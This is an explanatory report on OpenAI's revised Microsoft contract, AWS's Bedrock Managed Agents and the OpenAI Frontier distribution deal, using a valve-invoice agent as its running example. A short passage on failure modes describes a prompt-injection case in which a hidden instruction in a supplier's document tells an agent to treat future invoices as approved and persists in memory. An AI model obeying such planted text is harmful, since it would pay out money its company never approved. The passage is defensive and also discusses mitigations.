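Both companies had reasons to avoid a lawsuit. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI. According to Particle News, a source also suggested to the *Financial Times* that Microsoft might hesitate because regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were examining its cloud licensing. For OpenAI, a lawsuit would have put its new sales channel in doubt while Amazon had yet to pay $35 billion. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, Scott Bickley of the research firm Info-Tech advised early adopters to proceed with caution.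 He called the contract "quite convoluted" and thought its drafters had probably left some boundaries unclear on purpose.

Nadella and Altman then held a series of meetings, according to The Information's *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*. OpenAI had believed its contract allowed the Amazon arrangement, and Microsoft had disagreed. The companies changed the contract rather than test the question in court.

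### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April.

| Term | Earlier terms, as published | Terms from 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may sell | Stateless APIs only on Azure; non-API products developed with third parties on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
| First launch | No published right | OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, with an exception |
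| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive; the licence itself ran through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verified AGI; no published cap | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The first change ended the dispute. Once OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud, it no longer mattered legally whether the four calls about the valves were stateless or part of a stateful product, or whether AWS's machines or Azure's answered them. The term that tied Frontier and OpenAI's other products to Azure also lost its force. The next day, AWS announced that it would offer OpenAI's models. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said customers had been asking for this "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech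 After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). OpenAI already had agreements with AWS and Google, but AWS could not have sold the plain model API to ordinary customers under the February terms. Directions on Microsoft therefore understated the change when it described the amendment as an official blessing for what OpenAI was already doing with the two companies.

According to Nadella's account in October, Microsoft's exclusivity would have ended by the end of 2030 at the latest. Microsoft therefore gave up at most four years and eight months of it, and less if OpenAI had reached AGI sooner. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. The companies have not disclosed the size of those payments, so it is hard to judge which company benefited more.

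The licence lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products in its own software, such as its Copilot assistants, until the end of 2032. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from granting similar rights to Amazon or anybody else.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became more predictable for both companies. Under the October terms, the payments would have ended if a panel decided that OpenAI had built AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist. The payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and their total is capped. Neither company has published the cap or the percentage that OpenAI pays.

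The companies did not say whether the expert panel still has any role. In October they had also agreed that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement covers only models and products, so this provision may still be in force.

### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", though the announcement doesn't tie the phrase to a minimum share of OpenAI's business. More concretely, OpenAI must release its products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Directions on Microsoft took this to mean unable *or* unwilling, but read literally, the phrase requires both. The difference would matter if a new agent service needed a kind of storage that Azure lacked, and Microsoft wanted to add it but needed six months. Under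 the first reading, OpenAI could launch on AWS at once. Under the literal one, it would have to wait, because Microsoft had not declined to support the service.

The companies also did not say how long a product must be on Azure before it may appear elsewhere. One day might be enough, in which case the right would do AWS little harm. BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* listed the revenue cap and how Azure-first releases will work in practice among the questions to watch.

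Microsoft probably still earns something from OpenAI's sales through AWS. The companies said in February that the shared revenue included money from other cloud partnerships, and in April they kept the percentage the same without announcing any new exclusion. Microsoft's share will end after 2030, or earlier if OpenAI's payments reach the cap. OpenAI's spending commitment to AWS runs for eight years, so the partnership with Amazon should outlast Microsoft's share of the revenue.

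Microsoft's stake is also far larger than Amazon's. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), put the stake at about 25% on 30 June, down from 27% in October because OpenAI had issued new shares. At the $852 billion valuation, that is worth about $213 billion. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has kept growing since the exclusivity ended. In the year to June 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion, including the revenue share, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that it recorded $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of all its revenue. The annual figure does not separate Azure rental from OpenAI's revenue share, so the increase doesn't show how the April terms affected either. At the end of October, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft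 en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) still described the relationship as it stood under the April amendment, less exclusive but financially close, with OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure in place.

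## The Stateful Runtime Environment and how it runs agents

The April amendment to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft removed the legal obstacle to the main product Amazon and OpenAI had promised to build together. The next day, 28 April 2026, AWS opened a first version to selected customers under a different name, Bedrock Managed Agents. The service supplies software that a company would otherwise have to write before it could leave an agent working on a task for days.

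### What a developer must build on a stateless API

The agent that checks a supplier's invoice for 500 valves against a delivery of 460 is easy to demonstrate. Before a finance department can rely on it, though, a developer has to write a good deal of software around the model:

- a store for the history that has to accompany each request
- a record of each tool's state, such as which database searches have finished and which message is still waiting for a reply
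- rules for retries, because repeating a failed search is harmless and repeating a payment is not
- permissions that let the agent read the purchase order but not change the supplier's bank details
- logs, from which an auditor can later work out why the company paid for 460 valves.

Teams often rebuild all this for each new agent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available* (2026) describes teams repeating "the same plumbing" whenever they tried a different model or swapped a tool. AWS's *AgentCore harness [Preview]*, the documentation for a related AWS product, estimates that the work takes days before an agent can handle its first real task. The blogger dgallitelli (2026), who compared AWS's agent services just after the April launch, thought a production-ready version took weeks.

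In February OpenAI said the runtime was intended for work such as customer support that spans several systems and finance processes with approvals and audits. It would run inside the customer's AWS environment, under the security rules already in place there.

### From the February promise to the public preview

Amazon expected in February to launch the runtime "in the next few months".

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Time since the announcement |
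|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Amazon and OpenAI announce the runtime | |
| 28 April | AWS opens Bedrock Managed Agents in limited preview | 2 months |
| Early June | OpenAI's models and Codex become generally available on Bedrock, without Managed Agents | 3 months |
| 29 September | OpenAI presents Managed Agents at DevDay, its developer conference | 7 months |
| 1 December | OpenAI lists Managed Agents as being in public preview | 9 months |

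AWS announced the April version in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). The OpenAI models and Codex left preview about five weeks later, but Managed Agents did not. AWS listed it under "What's next" in *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026).

The date when the preview opened to everybody is less clear. A Chinese account of DevDay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), says OpenAI was launching Managed Agents with AWS but does not give the product's status. The public preview probably began then, and it had certainly begun by 1 December. The companies met their own timetable if a limited preview counts as a launch. If a launch means that any AWS customer can try the product, they probably took seven months, which is long for "a few". The full release has still not happened.

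Managed Agents may be the promised runtime under a new name. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* treats the two as the same product, but the April announcements from AWS and OpenAI never mention the Stateful Runtime Environment. dgallitelli, writing at the same time, described the runtime as still to come, but also advised readers who wanted it to choose Managed Agents.

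AWS's current product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, describes a jointly developed service in Bedrock that runs OpenAI's models and preserves an agent's context, as the companies had promised the runtime would. It is very likely the same project. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over stateless APIs the day before the service launched, so the word "stateful" no longer served a legal purpose, which may explain the new name.

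In September, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, spoke of an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI to build a "next-generation harness for fully managed agents" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*). He could have meant the product that OpenAI presented six days later, or a successor to it.

### What each layer stores

Bedrock Managed Agents combines three layers, each of which stores something different: an OpenAI model, the Codex harness (the software that runs OpenAI's coding agent), and AWS's AgentCore services.

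| Layer | What it stores | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Nothing about the task between calls | Bedrock | The length of one call |
| Codex harness | Instructions, history, tool results and summaries of earlier work | A managed runtime inside AWS | No published period on AWS's product page |
| AgentCore compute | Running programs and working files | A separate small virtual machine for each session, plus any file system the customer attaches | The machine's files for the session; an attached file system across sessions |
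| AgentCore memory | Conversations, and facts or preferences taken from them | AWS's memory service | 30 days for conversations; across sessions for extracted facts |
| Identity | The agent's AWS identity and its permissions | AWS's access system | Until an administrator changes them |
| Logs | A record of each action | AWS's logging services | No published period on AWS's product page |

The memory row describes AgentCore's standard service. AWS's product page attributes memory in Managed Agents to the "managed runtime", so the OpenAI service may store it differently.

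According to AWS, every call to the model runs on Bedrock, and in April customers could choose GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Customers pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) for the history sent with each call. Caching reduces this cost, and Amazon (2026) advertises a 90% discount on repeated input for the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock. If an agent makes 20 calls with the same 50,000 tokens of history, it uses a million tokens of input without caching. If the discount applies to all 19 repeats, the customer pays the equivalent of 145,000 tokens (50,000 + 19 × 5,000), about 85% less. An agent that waits two days between calls may lose the discount, because providers don't keep cached text indefinitely.

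The harness runs the loop that turns a model into an agent. It assembles the context and calls the model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Dominik Kundel, follows a message through this process and also covers approvals, which pause the loop until a person agrees to an action.

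Most of the public detail about the harness comes from OpenAI's own hosted version, the Agents API, which it released in public beta on 10 September. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes how the harness manages the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. As a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces earlier material with a shorter version that keeps what the agent needs to continue, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The harness can also load tool descriptions only when a task needs them, and divide a job among subagents, each with its own context. AWS attributes similar abilities to Managed Agents, which uses the same harness, but the two services may not always run the same version of it.

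The agent's programs run on AgentCore by default. It gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts in seconds and isolates the session's files and programs from those of other sessions, as AWS explained in *It's safe to close your laptop now* (2026). According to AWS's *Release notes*, customers can attach a shared file system for files that must outlast the microVM, and agents can save intermediate results there for later sessions or for one another.

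OpenAI recommends keeping the harness separate from this machine, and *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives security as one reason. The machine runs code that a model has written, perhaps after reading a malicious document, so passwords and access keys are safer elsewhere. Separation also protects the task, because if the machine fails, the harness can start a new one from a saved copy of the state.

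According to AWS, the short-term mode of AgentCore's memory service keeps conversations for 30 days, while the long-term mode also extracts preferences, facts and summaries that an agent can use in later sessions. Customers have to switch memory on. An agent with only short-term memory could resume the valve dispute after two days, but it would have lost the conversation if the supplier returned after two months.

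Every agent also has its own AWS identity, so an administrator can give the invoice agent access to the purchasing database without giving it to an agent that answers customers' emails. Separate identities also let an auditor see which agent did what. In April Amazon listed tools for enforcing authorisation policies and for observing and evaluating agents as planned features. AWS's current product page describes them as capabilities customers can use.

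### An invoice dispute that waits two days

Suppose the valves cost $20 each. The supplier has charged $10,000 for 500, but the warehouse recorded only 460. The company lets an agent pay a disputed invoice only after a manager approves. The steps below follow OpenAI's documentation for its hosted version of the harness, and the AWS version may differ in detail.

| Time | What happens | What the system now holds |
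|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The company's finance software opens a session and sends the invoice | The instructions, the list of tools, the invoice |
| 9:01 | The model requests the purchase order and the delivery record, and the harness fetches them | Both documents in the history, two entries in the log |
| 9:03 | The model writes a short program to compare the documents, and the harness runs it | A working file that shows 40 missing valves, worth $800 |
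| 9:05 | The model requests a payment of $9,200, and the payment tool demands approval | A pending payment with the amount and the reasons |
| Monday to Wednesday | The model does nothing | The history, the files and the pending payment |
| Wednesday, 9:05 | The manager approves, and the finance software passes the approval to the session | The manager's decision, added to the history |
| 9:06 | The harness resumes the task, and the payment tool sends the money | A payment reference in the history and the log |

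At 9:05 on Monday the session stops and waits. OpenAI says that in the hosted version, the company's software can look up a session's status and the actions it requires. OpenAI can also notify the software when the session's state changes, using a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another), so the software doesn't have to keep checking. The finance software then emails the manager. The developer could also schedule the same session to start again on Tuesday and send a reminder.

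Keeping the virtual machine running throughout would be wasteful. In April, dgallitelli gave AgentCore's prices as $0.0895 an hour for each processor and $0.00945 an hour for each gigabyte of memory in use. AWS doesn't charge for idle processors but still charges for memory, so holding 4 gigabytes for 48 hours would cost 4 × 48 × $0.00945 = $1.81. That is about 50 times the cost of ten minutes of active work on the same machine with two processors, which comes to under 4 cents. If the harness saves the state and shuts the machine down, the company pays only for storage during the pause.

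On Wednesday the harness starts a new machine, restores the files from the saved copy and sends the model the history along with the manager's approval. The quality of this record limits how well the model can continue Monday's work.

### AWS's own harness and the choice of model

Six days before the limited preview, AWS released its own harness, the AgentCore harness, which became generally available in June. It uses Strands Agents, AWS's open-source software for running the agent loop. Customers who want to run an OpenAI model inside AWS can therefore choose between AWS's agent loop and OpenAI's.

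| | Bedrock Managed Agents | AgentCore harness |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the loop | OpenAI (Codex harness) | AWS (Strands Agents) |
| Models | OpenAI only | Models on Bedrock, plus OpenAI's and Google's through their own services |
| Isolation | AgentCore compute by default, with a microVM for each session | A microVM for each session |
| Persistence | Context across steps, with memory in the managed runtime | Files and memory across sessions, once the customer sets memory up |
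| How software connects | OpenAI-compatible APIs, as of April | AWS's own API, as of April |
| Status in December 2026 | Public preview | Generally available |

The two provide similar isolation, since both can use the same machines. They differ more in the choice of model. AWS's own harness lets a customer switch from one developer's model to another's in the middle of a session without losing the context. If a new Claude model were better at reading invoices, the company could switch to it by changing one setting, whereas with Managed Agents it would have to move to another service.

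In return, the company gets a harness from the model's developer. dgallitelli thought that such a harness would probably get more out of each token than a general one, but that nobody outside the preview could test this in April. The argument is plausible because OpenAI can train its models and improve the harness together. Customers can now compare the two kinds of harness themselves, but neither Amazon nor OpenAI includes a comparison in its announcements.

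Managed Agents commits customers to OpenAI's models, but in April they could reach it through the same kinds of API that OpenAI offers directly, so moving their software to OpenAI's own platform might require few changes. The AWS harness lets customers choose the model but uses an API that only AWS offers. Both loops are open source, and a customer can run Codex on AgentCore without Managed Agents, as AWS described in June. Permissions, connections to company databases and months of stored memory are likely to be harder to move.

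Jassy said of the Stateful Runtime Environment on CNBC in February that there was "nothing else like that today". By December several similar products had been released or previewed, two of them by OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI had released the Agents API, which lets customers run an agent's programs on OpenAI's machines, their own, or those of nine partner companies, including Oracle and Cloudflare but not AWS. On 1 December AWS previewed Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a service Anthropic built for its own models. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) promotes it with much the same argument, that customers can build agents that stay in their AWS environment.

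Two limits of OpenAI's hosted version may send customers to AWS. The only place customers can choose to keep their data is the United States, and they can't use zero data retention, under which OpenAI would store none of their content. Running the agent's programs on their own machines doesn't change either limit, according to OpenAI's *Agents API*. On Bedrock, calls to OpenAI's models stay in the region the customer selects. A German bank that must keep its records in Europe could therefore rule out the Agents API, but it would still have to check that Managed Agents runs in a European region.

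### Prices, regions and limits

AWS's product page for Managed Agents lists no prices, regions or usage limits. Among related services, OpenAI's Agents API has no fee beyond the tokens and tools that agents use. AWS doesn't charge separately for the AgentCore harness, and customers of the Claude service pay only for the model and the AWS resources, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese news report. It would therefore be surprising if AWS charged extra for the OpenAI version alone. Wood told the trade publication CRN that the agents would have a "very, very low marginal cost" and that customers would pay only when they used them.

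The cost of computing gives some idea of what "low" means. dgallitelli worked through the case of a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day, each of them five minutes long, on a machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. If the processors are busy 40% of the time, the post estimates about $73 a day, or $2,200 a month. That is too low by the post's own account of the pricing, because it applies the 40% to memory as well. Charging for memory throughout gives:

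- processors: 10,000 × 5/60 hours × 40% × 2 × $0.0895 = $59.67
- memory: 10,000 × 5/60 hours × 4 × $0.00945 = $31.50

The total is $91.17 a day, or about $2,735 a month, which is less than a cent per session. Model charges are extra and could easily be larger than this total, especially when every call includes a long history.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. At the post's rate of $150 to $250 an hour, three weeks of one engineer's work costs $18,000 to $30,000, as much as 7 to 11 months of that computing. This is a reason to use a managed harness instead of writing one, but it doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI's and AWS's.

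AWS describes the infrastructure under Managed Agents as "globally available". AWS's own harness started in four regions (Oregon, Virginia, Frankfurt and Sydney), and oaoage reported 14 regions for the preview of the Claude service. The AgentCore compute service runs in 15 regions, and customers with stricter compliance needs can keep their agents' session data in a region for US government work, according to AWS.

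AgentCore allows 5,000 simultaneous sessions by default in the main US regions, according to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*. Amazon has written of customers who will run hundreds of thousands of agents. A customer with 200,000 agents could run only 2.5% of them at once under the default limit. That might be enough if most of them are waiting for approvals or new invoices at any given time, and a company can ask AWS to raise the limit.

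### What customers have measured

AWS's and OpenAI's announcements and the product page include no measurements of how reliably Bedrock Managed Agents works. Neither company gives the share of tasks that agents finish, how often a session fails to resume after a pause, or how much the service improves on a team's own software. The customers that AWS quotes offer no figures either. Salesforce's Joe Inzerillo called the service "a really exciting step forward", and Ben Kus of Box, which manages documents for businesses, described in April what agents built with it would do in future.

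Some customers of OpenAI's hosted version have reported improvements. Ciridae reported that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and that its agents responded four times as fast, mainly because subagents worked in parallel. According to 鲍 in *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放*, SafetyKit cut the cost of reviewing a case by 60%, and Hypha reduced failed responses by 86% after separating the harness from the machine that runs the agent's code.

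Hypha's result is the most relevant to the AWS service because it concerns a design choice that OpenAI recommends for agents generally. But without the original failure rate, an 86% cut could mean a fall from 7% to 1% or from 0.7% to 0.1%, a difference that would matter to a finance department. OpenAI released these figures to promote a launch, each customer compared the new system with its own old one, and companies with disappointing results had little reason to volunteer them. The figures make it plausible that a managed harness helps, but they don't show how much it would help on AWS, where the same loop runs with different machines and connections.

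Wood expects agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years", but AWS first gave customers access to the service at the end of April, so no customer can yet have run an agent on it for a year.

### How a long-running agent can go wrong

A stored history can become outdated. In the valve dispute, the missing 40 valves might arrive on Tuesday while the agent waits for the manager. On Wednesday, the history still lists 460 valves and the manager has approved $9,200, so the agent pays $800 too little even though the system restored Monday's state exactly. Compaction can cause a similar error if the shortened history keeps the figure of 460 but drops a note that the warehouse had yet to count one pallet.

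False information can do more damage in long-term memory because later sessions may also use it. A supplier's document might contain a hidden instruction to treat all future invoices from that supplier as approved. If the memory service saved this as a fact, it could influence payments months later. OpenAI advises developers to assume that people will attempt such attacks, known as prompt injection.

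The documented controls limit these problems without solving them. Customers can leave memory off or use only the short-term mode, in which conversations expire after 30 days. They can delete sessions in OpenAI's hosted version, and they can use the logs to trace an error afterwards. None of these controls checks whether a stored fact is still true, so the developer has to make the agent reread the delivery record just before it pays and send the case back to the manager if the number has changed.

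Overly broad permissions make an agent's errors more damaging. An agent that can read every supplier's file and pay any amount may do both after a single malicious instruction. The main safeguard is giving each agent a separate identity, and keeping access keys away from the machine that runs the model's code also helps. AWS previewed further controls in December, including a dollar limit on Bedrock model spending and checks that agents follow rules, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). The spending limit would cap an agent's bill for model calls but wouldn't stop it from paying the wrong supplier, because that money leaves through the company's payment system.

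The most awkward failure occurs when a restarted agent repeats an action it has already taken. Suppose the harness saves the task's state at 9:05 on Wednesday, the payment goes through at 9:06, and the machine fails before the harness can record the result. The harness then restores the 9:05 state, which includes the manager's approval but not the payment, so the agent pays again. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's files and history but doesn't undo its actions in outside systems.

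The usual remedy is to make the payment tool detect repeated requests. The tool gives each payment a key, and the payment system stores the key with the result. When the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result without sending more money. Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* describes such a design, with results stored in an AWS database, for tools that connect to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The key has to come from the invoice. If the agent created a new key for each attempt, the restored agent would send the second payment under a different key, and the payment system would accept it.

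## OpenAI Frontier and AWS's exclusive right to distribute it

Bedrock Managed Agents runs individual agents on OpenAI's models. The February deal also made AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for OpenAI Frontier, a platform from which a company manages all its agents together, including those from other developers. Nine months later, there is no public evidence that any AWS customer has bought Frontier through AWS.

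### What Frontier does for a company

Suppose a manufacturer uses three agents: one bought from OpenAI to check invoices, one built by its own engineers to plan deliveries, and one supplied by a software vendor to answer customers' emails. Each connects to the company's systems separately, and nobody has a full list of what the three can read or change. When it launched Frontier, OpenAI (2026) argued that this situation was common, and that a new agent could add complexity because it lacked the context to do its job well.

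Frontier connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications into what OpenAI calls a semantic layer, which gives the agents a common description of what the data in different systems means. In the manufacturer's purchasing system, "delivered" might mean the supplier has sent the goods, while in the warehouse system it means somebody has counted them. An invoice agent that confuses the two could pay for valves that never arrived.

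As in Managed Agents, each Frontier agent has its own identity and permissions, and the platform logs its actions. The Decoder reported that Frontier uses one access system for employees and agents. An administrator could therefore set the invoice agent's access in the same place as a new clerk's.

Agents on Frontier can run code, use tools and keep memories of earlier tasks. They can also operate other companies' software, such as Salesforce and Workday, according to *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026). Frontier's evaluation tools should show managers which agents do good work and help the agents improve, though OpenAI's launch post doesn't explain how these tools measure quality. *Management for Agents*, an article on the launch, described an interface in which administrators import agents, connect data and manage billing, but noted that OpenAI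 had revealed little about the system.

### Launch, customers and current state

OpenAI launched Frontier for a limited set of customers on 5 February 2026, three weeks before the Amazon deal. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first to adopt it, and BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had already piloted the approach. OpenAI planned to widen access over the following few months.

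OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers build and run their agents. In its main example, engineers at an unnamed company spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents that searched the logs, documents and code cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. OpenAI doesn't say how often the agents found the right cause. The work predates the launch, so it is better evidence for the general approach than for the finished platform.

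In November OpenAI was still promoting Frontier on its website. The engineers now come from the OpenAI Deployment Company, which helps organisations put AI into everyday use. The product page describes projects in energy, banking and other industries, but it does not state the customers' names, the price, the number of users or whether access is still limited.

### What the exclusive right covers

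The contract that defines AWS's right is private, so its limits have to be inferred from the five words in the announcement.

- *Exclusive* means that OpenAI may not give another company the same role. In some contracts, an exclusive distributor can even stop the supplier from selling its own product.
- *Third-party* rules out that reading here. It limits the exclusivity to companies other than OpenAI, which can go on selling Frontier itself. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but is a separate company, so the restriction should apply to it as well as to Google.
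- *Cloud* narrows the right to cloud providers. Consultancies such as McKinsey and Accenture, which joined OpenAI's Frontier Alliances programme in February, can presumably still help their clients adopt Frontier.
- *Distribution* means offering the product to customers, which is different from running it. Reuters left this word out and called AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud provider", which could suggest that only AWS may run Frontier.
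- *Provider* simply refers to AWS and adds no further right.

OpenAI can therefore sell Frontier directly to any company, including one that keeps its data on Azure or Google's cloud. Microsoft and Google cannot offer Frontier to their own cloud customers, but they can still sell competing platforms and supply the machines that run Frontier or a customer's agents.

The April amendment to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed AWS's exclusive right. Microsoft's permission for OpenAI to use other clouds could not release OpenAI from a promise to Amazon, and neither Amazon nor OpenAI has announced an end to the exclusivity. The amendment also requires OpenAI's products to "ship first on Azure", which may conflict with AWS's right. If that means selling them through Microsoft, OpenAI could not keep both promises for a new version of Frontier. There is no conflict if Azure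 only has to host the version that OpenAI sells directly.

### Where Frontier runs

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a February statement that Frontier would stay on Azure, but press accounts differed on where it would run for customers who bought it from AWS. GeekWire understood that it would remain on Microsoft's infrastructure. Axios reported in a corrected story that Bedrock would handle inference for these customers, while Azure would handle it for those who bought from OpenAI. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) described the same division. VentureBeat wrote that the application would stay on Azure, but then wrote that the entire application would run on AWS.

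GeekWire and Axios could both be right, because different parts of Frontier can run in different places. Azure could host the application in which administrators set permissions and read logs, while Bedrock runs the models. This is the most likely version of the February plan, since it also fits the statement by Microsoft and OpenAI. But the arrangement depended on calls to models on Bedrock falling outside Azure's exclusive rights, which is why Frontier became the focus of Microsoft's March threat to sue.

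In April, OpenAI gained the right to run Frontier entirely on AWS, but it is not known whether OpenAI has done so. Microsoft did not mention Frontier when it announced the amendment, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have announced a move. The February statement is still the latest official information on where Frontier runs.

### One purchase through AWS

Suppose the manufacturer keeps its records on AWS and wants to buy Frontier there for $1 million a year.

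| Step | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the contract | The manufacturer might sign with AWS, with OpenAI or with both | Undisclosed |
| Who sends the bill | Probably AWS | Undisclosed |
| Where the application runs | Azure, under the February statement; AWS, according to VentureBeat | Documented for February, unclear since April |
| Where the models run | Bedrock, according to Axios and InfoQ | Press reports only |
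| Where the agents run | On the manufacturer's own machines, in its cloud account or on machines that OpenAI provides | Documented |
| Where the data sits | The original records can stay where they are; the location of the agents' memories and logs is unknown | Partly documented |
| Who gets paid | OpenAI and presumably AWS, in unknown proportions; Microsoft, through its share of OpenAI's revenue | Partly documented |

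The guess about billing is based on a similar product, ChatGPT Enterprise. Companies have been able to buy it through their existing AWS billing arrangements since 9 November, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. Frontier could be sold the same way, but neither company has said it would be.

For a regulated business, the most serious unknown may be where its data goes. Even if the original records stay on AWS, an agent has to send text from them to wherever the model runs. If Azure hosts the application, the agents' memories and logs might be stored there too, even though the customer bought Frontier from AWS. A company that chose AWS to keep all its data in one cloud would have to settle this before signing.

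AWS, OpenAI and Microsoft could all earn money from the sale. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If, hypothetically, AWS kept $100,000 of the $1 million and OpenAI recorded the other $900,000 as revenue, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $180,000, unless its payments had already reached the cap.

### Whether AWS customers can buy Frontier

As of December 2026, nothing public shows that customers can buy Frontier through AWS. On 1 December, in a post for AWS's annual conference, re:Invent, OpenAI listed what it offers through AWS. The list included its models, Codex, the preview of Managed Agents and ChatGPT Enterprise, but not Frontier. OpenAI's product page for Frontier shows no way to buy it through AWS. The products AWS wanted its sales partners to promote in October were all its own (AgentCore, AWS Context and Amazon Quick), according to *AWS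 AI Chief On Making AI 'Cheap And Easy'* (Haranas, 2026). There are no published terms of sale, sales figures or named customers for Frontier through AWS.

If Frontier had been ready for AWS customers in general, re:Invent would have been an obvious place to promote it. AWS could still have sold it privately, since large software contracts are often negotiated and OpenAI told interested companies at the launch to contact its staff.

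In an internal memo from April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, described customer demand since the Amazon announcement as "frankly staggering", GeekWire reported. She also wrote that OpenAI was working hard to turn the partnership into "a scaled distribution channel", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The memo concerned Bedrock, not Frontier in particular, and it described enquiries rather than sales, since AWS did not open the first services under the new partnership until two weeks later.

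The platform's name is also easily confused with "frontier models", a common term for the most advanced models that is unrelated to the platform. OpenAI used the term in June when it announced that its frontier models were generally available on AWS.

Neither company has explained why Frontier hasn't appeared on AWS. One possible reason is that the April amendment let AWS sell OpenAI's models and Codex directly, which gave it simpler products to launch first. AWS may also be in less of a hurry because Frontier would partly compete with AgentCore, which already handles identity, memory and logging for agents.

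### What the exclusivity is worth

Analysts who wrote soon after the announcement thought the right was valuable. Jason Wong of the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive that it was a "gamechanger" for competition between cloud providers. Wong said businesses want Frontier's controls and monitoring, which AWS could combine with Bedrock and AgentCore. Belkhit (2026), in *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*, called the exclusivity a new "moat" for AWS, an advantage that rivals would struggle to copy. Belkhit also expected AWS to benefit as consultancies brought Frontier to their clients, but warned that security worries would make businesses cautious about complex agents. Constellation Research, in *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership*, saw a benefit for OpenAI as well, since AWS is the largest cloud provider and could offer Frontier to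 many customers.

Some of this enthusiasm comes from reading the right too broadly. CIO Dive described AWS as having exclusive *operation* of Frontier, but the companies never announced that. AWS has an exclusive right over one way of buying the product, and customers can also buy it from OpenAI. A business on Google's cloud can do this and connect Frontier to the data it already holds there, because OpenAI designed the platform to work across several clouds.

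CIO Dive cited estimates by Synergy Research Group that AWS has 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 companies want Frontier, of which 60 prefer to buy from OpenAI and 40 through a cloud provider. If all three providers could sell it and the 40 divided in proportion to market share, AWS would get about 18 (40 × 28/63). With the exclusive right it could get all 40, a gain of 22. But those 22 mainly use Azure or Google's cloud, and many might rather buy from OpenAI than open an AWS account for a single product. If all 22 bought from OpenAI, AWS would have the same 18 customers as it would without the exclusive right.

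AWS's strongest selling point for Frontier is convenience for its existing customers. GeekWire reported that Garman told an audience in April that customers already had their applications and data on AWS and trusted its security, but had been forced "to go to other places" for OpenAI's models. Those customers would have this convenience even if Microsoft and Google sold Frontier too, so the exclusive right only denies it to customers of the other clouds.

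AWS's exclusive right also covers Frontier by name, but OpenAI now has other ways to sell agents. Since September it has offered the Agents API directly to developers, and the April amendment lets it put its other agent products on Azure or Google's cloud. If OpenAI moved some of Frontier's functions into one of those products, the published wording doesn't show whether AWS would still have exclusive rights to them.

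## OpenAI models on Bedrock and in Amazon's own products

OpenAI's most advanced models arrived on AWS the day after Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, although Frontier has not publicly appeared there. The February announcement had not promised the models, because only Azure could sell OpenAI's stateless API at the time.

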